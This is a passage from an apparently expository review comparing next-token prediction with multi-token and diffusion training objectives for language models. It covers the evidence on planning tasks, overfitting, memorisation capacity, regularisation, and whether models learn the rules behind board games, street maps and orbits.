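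These results don't isolate the effect of the training objective. Nolte and colleagues did not retrain the A* baseline, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. In their own comparison on depth-first mazes, the architecture changed along with the objective. The masked models had an encoder, which reads the visible tokens, and a separate decoder, which fills in the hidden ones. The next-token models had only a decoder. The researchers chose the decoder-only design because it beat the encoder-decoder under next-token training. That made the baseline stronger, but it didn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. Implementation details also had large effects. Storing positional information at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the accuracy of masked prediction from 40% to 93.8% on 30×30 mazes.

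It is also unclear whether the masked models learned a general method for solving mazes. After training on 20×20 mazes, the masked model solved none of the 10×10 mazes it was tested on, while the next-token model solved 21%. When the researchers placed each small maze in the corner of a random 20×20 maze, the masked model solved all of them and the next-token model solved 29%. The masked model could evidently find the route through a small maze, but only when the input was the size it had trained on. Neither model could solve mazes larger than those it had trained on.

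### Tasks with many right answers

Unlike a maze with a single correct route, the tasks Nagarajan and colleagues studied have many valid outputs, and the model should produce new ones rather than repeat its training data. Their central example is a pun about spies who wear sneakers. The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it before mentioning spies and shoes.

Their simplest task, sibling discovery, has the same structure. There are five parents with 500 children each, and a valid output names two children of one parent and then the parent. The natural procedure is to choose the parent first and then pick two of its children. They call this hidden choice a latent plan. A model that learned to plan this way would need to know only each child's parent, a total of 2,500 facts.

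Under teacher forcing, both children are already in the input when the model predicts the parent. It can predict the parent by identifying the one they share, so training on this last token does little to teach it to choose a parent in advance. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model then learns to predict the second child directly from the first. There are about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings, and the larger of their models trained on only 50,000 examples. Their argument is about how much data the model needs, and they expect the gap between objectives to narrow as the training set grows. A next-token model could still infer the parent from the first child and then choose another of its children, but they argue that its objective helps it less in learning to do so.

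The other three tasks are harder to fix by reordering the tokens, because no token naturally comes first. In triangle discovery, the model has to recall three mutually connected nodes from a graph of 999 nodes that it knows only through training examples. Circle construction and line construction involve no stored graph. The model writes a shuffled list of edges that must form one circle or one line through nine nodes, and a list counts as new only if the shuffling is new.

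Nagarajan and colleagues scored each model by the share of its samples that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. They fine-tuned Gemma, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters, with either next-token training alone or a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The mixture raised the score on all four tasks, by nearly five times on the two discovery tasks, even though the researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit next-token training. A much smaller diffusion model, with 90 million parameters, scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size. Teacherless training helped the small transformers much less than it helped Gemma, and sometimes not at all.

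Most of the points that next-token models lost were for copying training examples. In sibling discovery, a small next-token model's score rose for 10,000 steps and then fell. The model was still producing a wide variety of valid triplets, so its score fell because more of them came from the training set. The teacherless model's score kept rising and overtook it at around 20,000 steps. On the two construction tasks, however, small models trained on the multi-token objectives, especially diffusion, copied slightly more than next-token models, though their overall scores were no lower.

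The multi-token objectives reduce copying without preventing the model from memorising its training data. In the experiments, every training example began with an arbitrary string of letters, called a seed. A multi-token model reproduced the matching training example perfectly when given a seed from training, but copied much less when given a new one, so it had also learned to produce new outputs. The seeds limit how far this result extends, since the Gemma models scored close to zero without them.

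The results of reversing the token order support only part of the latent-plan argument. In sibling discovery, putting the parent first improved next-token training, as the argument implies. But next-token training still did much worse than teacherless training on the original order, and teacherless training on the reversed order did best. Hiding the prefix must therefore help in some way besides removing this one shortcut.

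Nagarajan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. Adding the teacherless objective consistently improved summary quality, measured by overlap with reference summaries. At equal quality, the larger models, but not the smaller ones, also wrote slightly more varied summaries on one of two datasets.

### Results on ordinary language

The gains from multi-token heads on ordinary language are smaller and less reliable. In the summarisation results of *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), predicting two tokens raised one overlap score by 0.51 points, from 26.23 to 26.74, after training on 200 billion tokens. After 500 billion tokens, the gain was 0.28 points. According to Aynetdinov and Akbik, the same work found that the benefit grows with model size, and Nagarajan and colleagues cite it as evidence that the method harms models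 of around 300 million parameters. The AI company DeepSeek has since used multi-token prediction to train its V3 model.

Aynetdinov and Akbik trained smaller models, with 1.3 billion and 3 billion parameters, for a single pass over about 1.7 billion tokens of text, then tested only the next-token head of each. The table gives bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The last column shows models that began training with four heads and dropped them one at a time until only the next-token head remained. Those figures were calculated from the percentage changes they report.

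| Unit of text | Parameters | Next-token | Four heads | Four heads, then fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of words | 1.3B | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.12 |
| Parts of words | 3B | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Bytes | 1.3B | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Bytes | 3B | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

With ordinary tokens, four heads made both models worse at predicting text, and gradually removing the extra heads during training only partly reversed this. Models trained on single bytes did better than the next-token baseline when they ended training with one head. Aynetdinov and Akbik suggest that a small model can hold only limited information about upcoming text at each position, which may be enough to predict four bytes but not four word fragments.

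*KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean–English model, reached a similar conclusion. It compared the two objectives by training a 1.33-billion-parameter model with each on 60 billion tokens of English web text. Multi-token prediction averaged 41.35% across the benchmarks, against 43.38% for next-token prediction, and the full model used next-token prediction. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, multi-token prediction scored 49.1% and next-token prediction 65.2%. Multi-token prediction did better on several question-answering benchmarks, which the paper takes as a sign that it helps with factual recall or multi-step reasoning. I would not rely on that interpretation, because on one of those benchmarks, OpenBookQA, multi-token prediction scored 27.6% and next-token prediction 23.0%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

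 That is weak evidence of reasoning in either model.

These experiments provide little evidence about overfitting. Aynetdinov and Akbik trained their models on each document only once, so the models could not memorise it through repetition, and the comparison measures how efficiently models learn from new text under each objective. The maze models, by contrast, made up to 3,000 passes over the same examples. An objective that sets a new problem on every pass can help much more in that setting.

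Another line of work still predicts a single position but accepts more than one answer. In *Beyond Tokens*, Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on about 8,000 sentences per dataset. Their concept training rewarded the model for predicting synonyms or broader terms as well as the original noun, so that "mother" would count where the text had "mom". This removes the pressure to reproduce exact wording, but it doesn't require the model to look further ahead. They report that the concept-trained models beat the next-token baselines on all seven of their benchmarks. In their detailed results, however, a next-token baseline has the highest score on a test of logical inference between sentences, and another ties for first place on hate-speech detection. Comparing best scores also favours concept training, because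 its best score was chosen from 32 trained variants, against eight for next-token training.

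## Does next-token training overfit as models grow?

Whether a larger model overfits depends first on how often it sees the same text. In single-pass pretraining, the model predicts each passage before training on it, so the training loss approximately measures performance on unseen text. Memorising a document's exact wording lowers the loss only if that wording appears again, as it does when the dataset contains duplicates. Extra parameters can still lower the loss by capturing patterns that recur in other documents. From the second pass onwards, memorising exact wording does help, because the same passages appear again. The training loss can then keep falling after the model has stopped learning anything that improves its predictions on new text, and a larger model can memorise more details that don't generalise.

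*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that up to four passes over a dataset improve a next-token model nearly as much as the same amount of new text. Developers may soon need many more passes than that. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the compute used for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%.

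### How much a model can store

A probability distribution over a vocabulary of ω tokens has ω − 1 free numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Fitting n unrelated distributions should therefore take about n(ω − 1) parameters. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) prove in *Next-token prediction capacity* that a transformer with k parameters can match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most k/(ω − 1) distinct contexts, and that even a one-layer transformer can reach that number up to a constant factor. If the distributions come from counting tokens in a finite set of documents, the upper limit is about twice as high. In a numerical experiment, a transformer with roughly the minimum number of parameters needed reached the lowest possible loss through ordinary training.

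For a model with a million parameters and a vocabulary of 2,048, the first limit is about 489 contexts. Morris and colleagues used the same vocabulary size, and at their rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a million parameters could store about 327,000 random tokens of 11 bits each. The two results are compatible because the theorem requires the model to fit any set of distributions exactly, including ones that spread probability unevenly over the whole vocabulary. In long random strings, nearly every context has only one continuation, which takes far fewer bits to store than a full distribution.

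The rate also depends on what the model stores. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in its own family of transformers. When Morris and colleagues doubled numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

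Kim and colleagues trained on 200 million tokens of web text, and estimated that the best single model they could train on it would reach a held-out loss of 3.43. Assuming the loss is in the usual natural-log units, that is about 4.95 bits per token, so the corpus contains about 990 million bits that such a model could not predict from general patterns. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.4 billion parameters could hold about 5 billion bits, five times as much as it would need to memorise the corpus.

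Single-pass training on abundant data is at the other extreme. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. It could hold about 29 billion bits. Even if each token carried only one unpredictable bit, the data would contain about 520 times as much information as the model could memorise.

These comparisons are rough. The rate of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, trained for a million steps on random data. It also describes how much a model can store, and training may leave much of that capacity unused. Still, Morris and colleagues found that the ratio of data to capacity predicts how performance on unseen data changes. Performance got worse as they enlarged the dataset towards a model's capacity, then rapidly improved once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation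 they offer is that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, which leads it to generalise.

### Sums and capital cities

If limited capacity pushes a model towards general rules, small models should sometimes generalise where large ones memorise. *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025) tested this with four character-level transformers. The arithmetic dataset contained 196 expressions, covering all additions and subtractions of two single digits except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The factual dataset contained 50 statements about capital cities. The models trained on each dataset separately and then on both together. In the test, each model had ten attempts at each of the four missing problems.

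| Parameters | Missing problems solved | Capitals recalled | Missing problems, joint training | Capitals, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The parameter counts are for the arithmetic models; the models for the other tasks are slightly larger. When trained on arithmetic alone, the three larger models correctly answered every problem in their training data and none of the problems left out of it. The second-smallest model got a couple of the left-out additions right early in training but later got them wrong. The largest still failed after 1.5 million training steps, compared with 30,000 in the main experiment, so it was probably not just slow to generalise.

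Barron and White conclude that memorisation and generalisation trade off as models grow. I think their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the contrast depends on four problems and one successful model. They found that model by increasing the width until a transformer could learn basic arithmetic. For each model, they recorded the best score it reached during training, using an evaluation that included the missing problems. The largest model also used a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others. However, the pattern held when they repeated the experiments with the same weight decay and dropout for every model.

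The successful model hadn't learned general arithmetic either. When Barron and White extended the range of inputs to 19, it solved none of the new additions and 4.75% of the new subtractions. The joint training results also count against their explanation. The second-smallest model no longer had room for all the capitals, which should have pushed it towards the arithmetic rule, but it still solved none of the missing problems. Since every model was trained on next-token prediction, the experiment can't show whether that objective was responsible. In the maze experiments of Nolte and colleagues, larger next-token models did better on new mazes.

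### Larger models on the same text

Kim and colleagues' experiments are a better test for language models. They fixed the dataset at 200 million tokens, put no limit on compute, and trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual training settings, more passes over the data first lowered the held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model and then raised it. They next chose the best number of passes and the best learning rate for each model size, but the model with 1.4 billion parameters still did worse than the one with 600 million, as the claim predicts.

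It disappeared when they also tuned the weight decay, a standard way to discourage overfitting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the loss:

loss + (λ/2) × the sum of the squared parameters,

where λ sets its strength. A parameter can stay large only if the training data keep pushing it away from zero. Patterns that recur across many documents do this more often than the details of a single document, so the penalty should weaken memorised details more. Developers commonly set λ to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed about 30 times as much. The second column below compares each model's estimated capacity with the 990 million bits in the corpus, and the other columns give the settings that worked best.

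| Parameters | Capacity relative to corpus | Passes over the data | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.5 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 1.1 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 2.2 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 5.1 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the held-out loss fell steadily with model size and closely followed the formula

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 3.8 for the smallest model and 3.47 for the largest. The targets and the visible input were the same as before, and the models still trained on next-token prediction. So a model can have five times the capacity it needs to memorise its training data and still do better on new text than a smaller model.

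Averaging several models made better use of the data than enlarging a single one, though. Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their outputs. Three of them together beat 3.43, the loss that the formula predicts for an infinitely large single model. They estimate that adding more models would bring the loss down to 3.34, or to 3.27 if each model trained for more passes with less weight decay. Those settings make the individual models overfit more, which Kim and colleagues suggest may help them learn different things from the same text. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also finds that averaging has predictable returns. The part of the loss that averaging can remove shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/E for an ensemble of E models.

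A shortage of data still costs larger models more. The Chinchilla law, a standard formula for single-pass training, predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The formula adds the effects of N and D, so it implies that cutting the data from 400 million to 100 million tokens would raise the loss by the same amount at every model size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters for many passes over the data, tuning the weight decay for each. They found that having less data raised the loss more in larger models. Their explanation is that a small model can't make full use of even the smaller dataset, so it gains little from more text.

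They propose a formula in which the two shortages interact:

loss = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Here U is the number of unique tokens in the dataset, however often the model sees them, and ρ controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from model size to data. They fitted each formula to the losses at 100, 200 and 300 million tokens and used it to predict those at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for their formula and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. In both formulas, the loss never rises with N. When weight decay is well tuned, scarce data reduces the benefit of a larger model but does not make it perform worse than a smaller one.

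### Does another objective avoid the problem?

Kim and colleagues saw overfitting with ordinary weight decay. To check whether it is specific to next-token prediction, researchers can train the same basic transformer on the same text using masked diffusion, which fills in hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 next-token models and 100 diffusion models, with between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes over the data, and longer training led to overfitting. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was not yet overfitting. The diffusion loss is an upper bound, so the true loss may be lower. But diffusion learned much more slowly. With the amount of training recommended for a single pass, its loss was 10.65, compared with 7.07 for next-token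 prediction.

They attribute the advantage of diffusion models to being trained to predict tokens in many orders. To test this, they trained next-token models on the original text and on randomly reordered versions of it. Adding more orderings lowered the loss and delayed overfitting, and with 16 orderings the models performed nearly as well as diffusion models. This supports their explanation, although each ordering also gave the model a new version of the same data.

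In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained next-token and diffusion models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters for 96 passes over a billion tokens. Across their evaluations, larger next-token models did worse, while larger diffusion models did better. The smallest diffusion model outperformed every next-token model. This comes close to the evidence needed for the first half of the claim, because both objectives were tested with the same data, model sizes and number of passes.

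The comparison favours diffusion partly because it stops at 96 passes. When Ni and colleagues trained diffusion models for up to 1,000 passes, the models also overfitted, and the larger ones did so sooner. This matches the effect of size under next-token prediction, but it appeared much later in training. They estimate that diffusion needs at least 100 times as much training compute as next-token prediction to reach its best performance. In runs of 96 billion training tokens, diffusion had not overtaken next-token prediction by the end of the run when more than about 1.5 billion of the tokens were unique.

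Ni and colleagues also found that a next-token model with 1 billion parameters kept improving on multiple-choice questions after its held-out loss had begun to rise, which complicates the use of that loss as a measure of overfitting. Suppose the loss on the correct answer rises from 2.0 to 2.5 while the average loss on the wrong answers rises from 2.5 to 3.5. The model now gives the correct answer a lower probability, but the gap in loss between the correct and wrong answers has grown from 0.5 to 1.0. Ni and colleagues observed a widening gap of this kind and suggest that it arises because repeated training makes the model overconfident on some pieces of text. A rising held-out loss still means that the model predicts new text less well, but it need not mean that the model has become worse at every task.

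In smaller experiments, too, the objective affected when overfitting began. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that next-token training converged faster and overfitted earlier than diffusion with the same data, number of steps and model dimensions. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) trained models on a mixture of the two losses. When data were very limited, more than 32 passes over the data with the next-token loss led to overfitting, while fewer than eight left the models undertrained. For 16 or fewer repetitions in total, the paper recommends giving the diffusion loss about 1/64 of the weight, which adds the ability to use context from both directions without reducing next-token performance.

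### Whether regularisation explains the difference

Diffusion changes the visible input, the targets and the tokens counted in the loss together. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested the change to the input separately from the other two. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens. One model used ordinary next-token prediction and another used diffusion. A third predicted every next token, but with some of the earlier tokens randomly hidden from its input.

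The ordinary model's held-out loss began to rise after about 28 passes, and its benchmark scores began to fall after about 84. The diffusion model and the next-token model with hidden input kept improving, with almost identical losses and scores. Hiding part of the input while keeping the next-token loss therefore produced nearly all the benefit of diffusion in this experiment. The average score on six benchmarks was 46.8% for the ordinary model and about 48% for the other two. Other forms of regularisation did better, with next-token models reaching 50.0% with a weight decay of 0.5 and 51.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

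Ni and colleagues also hid input tokens from next-token models, which helped but left them well behind diffusion. Prabhudesai and colleagues found no improvement from hiding tokens. One possible reason is how they chose the proportion to hide. Ni and colleagues tested fixed proportions from 10% to 90%, and performance collapsed when the proportion was too high. Gao and colleagues drew a new proportion for each sequence, as diffusion does, so their model saw both nearly complete and heavily masked text. The experiments also used different model sizes and datasets, which may have contributed to the different results.

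Xu and colleagues tested weight decay under both objectives. The table shows the held-out losses of models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens.

| Objective | Weight decay of 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Masked diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With the usual weight decay, they reproduced the advantage of diffusion. Stronger weight decay helped both objectives but helped next-token prediction more, and their losses ended up comparable. They report the same result for models with 140 million and 664 million parameters. Diffusion's figure was slightly higher, but it is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that diffusion is worse. They also tuned diffusion less thoroughly, using the weight decay chosen for next-token training. These results suggest that much of the earlier gap came from comparing diffusion with poorly regularised next-token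 models.

Xu and colleagues found that hiding some input tokens still helped after they had tuned the weight decay. They added a second next-token loss, computed on a partly hidden copy of each sequence, to the ordinary one. This lowered the held-out loss by about 0.006 for the smallest model and by 0.03 for the largest, from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the added loss helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data when they trained on 200 to 400 million tokens. The larger gain in larger models suggests that strong weight decay had not removed all the overfitting. The largest benchmark improvement, from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score 50%.

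None of these experiments cleanly separates the effects of model size from those of the training objective. Ni and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, but without the strong weight decay that Kim and colleagues found necessary for large models. Xu and colleagues compared strongly regularised models under both objectives, but only up to 664 million parameters. Next-token prediction could therefore still overfit more than diffusion at larger sizes, even when both have well-chosen settings. The results more clearly support the narrower claim that weakly regularised next-token models can get worse with size when trained for many passes over little text.

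### What the loss asks a model to memorise

The number of tokens counted in the loss also affects how much a model has to store. Suppose each example in a training set is a parity question with 50 random bits and a one-bit answer. If the loss counts only the answer, a model can memorise each example with one bit. If the loss also counts the question, memorising the example takes 51 bits, since no rule can predict the random bits. A model with a fixed capacity could therefore memorise about fifty times as many examples when the loss counts only the answer.

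This doesn't settle which loss generalises better. Counting every token in the loss makes it harder to memorise the whole dataset, but it also uses capacity on details irrelevant to the answer. In Zhang and Chen's experiments on chaining two facts, counting only the answer mostly worked better. On ordinary text, Gao and colleagues found almost equal performance from their model with hidden input, which had to predict every next token, and their diffusion model, which had to predict only the hidden ones. The two models also differed in their targets and in the directions in which they could attend, so this is only indirect evidence about which tokens to count.

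A trace of intermediate steps adds still more tokens to the target. For a 50-bit parity question, a model that memorised the running parities without learning the rule would have to store up to 50 bits per example, compared with one bit for the answer alone. Step supervision can increase the storage needed for memorisation while making the rule easier to express.

Writing intermediate tokens does not, in general, let a model store more answers with the same number of parameters. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025) prove this in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* for datasets of N questions with single-token answers. In the worst case, the number of parameters needed to memorise the dataset grows in proportion to N, ignoring smaller factors, even if the model can write any sequence it likes before answering. The theorem is about what a transformer can represent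 and does not cover what training will find. Some datasets are also much easier to store than the worst case. Parity is one example, because a rule that combines two bits at a time takes the same few parameters however many examples the dataset contains.

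## Whether next-token models learn the rules behind their data

A model can predict held-out sequences well without having learned the rules that produced them. Researchers therefore often train models on sequences from a small world whose rules are known, such as a board game, a city's streets or a solar system. At any moment this world is in some state, such as an arrangement of pieces on a board. The training sequences usually list only the moves, so a model that follows the rules has to work out the state from them.

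Perfect next-token prediction would be enough to recover the rules of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model that allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence also generates exactly the legal games. But a model can predict almost perfectly without learning the rules. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though its output doesn't depend on the board.

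### How to test for the rules

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read the state from a model's internal activations. If it works on new sequences, the activations contain information about the state, but the model may not use that information. The result also depends on how the researchers describe the state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite earlier work on the board game Othello in which probes gave different results when pieces were labelled black or white than when they were labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

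An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its activations, by changing them and checking whether the output changes as the rules imply. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a small transformer on sequences from several random processes. They took the model's internal summary of a sequence from process B and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from process A. The model then predicted with B's probabilities, so the summary was controlling its predictions. A result like this covers only the part of the computation that the researchers altered.

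Some tests need only the model's outputs. If two openings lead to the same position, the same continuations should be legal after both. Vafa, Chen and their co-authors test whether a model accepts the same continuations after such pairs, which they call sequence compression, and whether it tells different positions apart, which they call sequence distinction. In both tests, a continuation counts as accepted only if every token meets a probability cut-off, which they set at 1%. The compression test is strict. They sampled 30 continuations after one opening and scored the pair zero if the model rejected any of them after the other. If each continuation were 25 tokens long, a model that rejected one token in 1,100 would fail half the pairs.

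An adversarial test searches for legal sequences after which the model makes an illegal move. Finding one proves that the model has not fully learned the rules, but a weak search may miss sequences that would expose an error. In a transfer test, researchers fine-tune the model on small new tasks whose answers depend only on the state, such as whether black has more pieces than white. If pretraining has taught the model to organise sequences by state, the fine-tuned model should give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same board. A model can fail this test and still use the board to choose its moves.

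### Boards and beliefs

The best-known evidence that next-token models recover a hidden state comes from Othello. Li and colleagues trained transformers on game transcripts to predict the next move. The models did well at naming legal moves, and a probe could read the board from their activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) report in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that three groups have argued that this board information also causally affects the models' moves.

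Vafa and colleagues applied their stricter tests to the model that Li and colleagues had trained on synthetic games. It scored 0.98 out of 1 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. When they replaced half its moves with random legal ones, 99% of the games remained valid.

The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, but many processes leave their state uncertain. A hidden Markov process moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each move. To predict it as well as possible, an observer needs a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. Let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting token x. After seeing x, the new belief is

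η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾ and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. If an observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence starts sees 0 then 1, the next token must be the random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it must be 0. If the observer sees 1 then 0 instead, the next token is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. The two histories therefore give the same next-token prediction but different beliefs about the position in the cycle.

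They trained transformers on sequences from other processes of this kind and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in the activations. One process has three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The regression recovered this fractal from the 64-dimensional activations of the last layer. It worked almost as well when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

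Another process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. Next-token training had therefore preserved distinctions that the model did not need for predicting the next token, presumably because they helped it predict later ones. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same geometry in recurrent networks. These processes are very small, however, and a regression alone cannot show that a model uses the beliefs it represents.

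### Streets and orbits

The street-map experiments used a much larger world, a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues built routes between the start and end points of taxi rides and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. All the models trained on next-token prediction, some with shortest paths, some with shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and some with random walks.

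| Training routes | Training tokens | Legal next turns | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 1.7 billion | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

In the last column, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one. Without these detours, at least 96% of every model's routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The random-walk model would have scored 100% on compression if the test had looked only one token ahead, which is why the usual check for legal moves missed the problem.

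They also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. This partly addresses the worry about how strict the compression test is, because random errors alone would not have distorted the map so badly.

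Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in large language models. GPT-4 solved all of their three-person seating puzzles in which the clues fixed the arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression. That test allowed written reasoning before each answer, so it is weak evidence about next-token training in particular.

The orbit experiments asked whether a model that predicts planets' positions also learns the law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each describing a different solar system. On new systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

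F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers next trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 systems and searched for formulas that fitted its predictions. Five samples of systems led to five different formulas, one of them F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). An oracle that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

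The force task may understate what the model learned. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit when the sun is far heavier, so the training sequences carry little information about it. The oracle, by contrast, received the masses as input. Accurate prediction also doesn't require the gravitational law, since Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the failure remains unclear. The architecture may contribute, since Lemos and colleagues recovered the law from orbital data with a graph neural network that had Newton's laws of motion built in, as Vafa and colleagues note.

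Transfer also failed in Othello. On new tasks, a transformer pretrained on next-token prediction was no more likely than one starting from random parameters to give similar answers for move histories that led to the same board, with scores of 0.703 and 0.708 respectively. Models fine-tuned to write out the board often produced wrong boards that still had the correct set of legal next moves. The researchers suggest that pretrained models group boards by their legal moves, which is roughly what next-token prediction requires.

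That explanation may be compatible with the belief-state results, although they seem to conflict because the models there kept distinctions that were not needed to predict the next token. In the process with 36 belief states, Shai and colleagues found the full geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers, not in the last layer alone. Fine-tuning could mostly rely on the information that remains near the output, although neither group tested this.

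### Chess under four objectives

Most of this work keeps the objective fixed, but Balogh and Jelasity varied it, training 24 models with 86 million parameters on six sets of chess games. They tested only for soundness, meaning that every move the model chooses is legal. A stronger standard would also require the model to allow every legal move, but they cite a 1967 theorem by Gold that rules out learning such a model from samples, even for simple formal languages.

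One objective was ordinary next-token prediction. Another used the same input but replaced the recorded move with a distribution that gave equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every square that piece could reach. The other two added a loss for reading the board from the last layer with a linear probe. The table shows how often models broke the rules against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A move is one player's turn, and the game lengths exclude ten opening moves taken from the training data.

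| Training games | Failures, next-token | Failures, legal-move distribution | Average length, next-token | Average length, legal-move distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 97.5% | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 93.1% | 92.9 | 112.2 |
| 10 million random | 67.3% | 87.4% | 106.5 | 131.3 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 99.4% | 65.4 | 49.4 |
| 8 million from the Stockfish engine | 14.9% | 91.3% | 51.8 | 129.1 |
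| 16 million human, from Lichess | 10.7% | 91.4% | 50.4 | 131.7 |

Models trained on the legal-move distribution usually played longer games but broke a rule in more of them. Balogh and Jelasity take the longer games as a sign that this objective teaches the rules more directly. On the Lichess data, the difference in length could also come from how well the models play. The next-token model completed nearly 90% of its games without breaking a rule, and the average game lasted only 50 moves, so most games must have ended legally and early. A model trained to imitate strong players can end a game by beating a random opponent, while one trained to treat all legal moves alike keeps playing and has more chances to break a rule.

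The strongest attack allows a fairer comparison. It looks ahead for the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely, and it defeated every model trained on random games in at least 97% of games. After training on 10 million random games, next-token models lasted 52 moves against it, while legal-distribution models lasted 81. With 500,000 games, the legal-distribution model did slightly worse than the next-token model. Training on the distribution of legal moves seems to help when there is plenty of data, but the model can still be made to play illegal moves.

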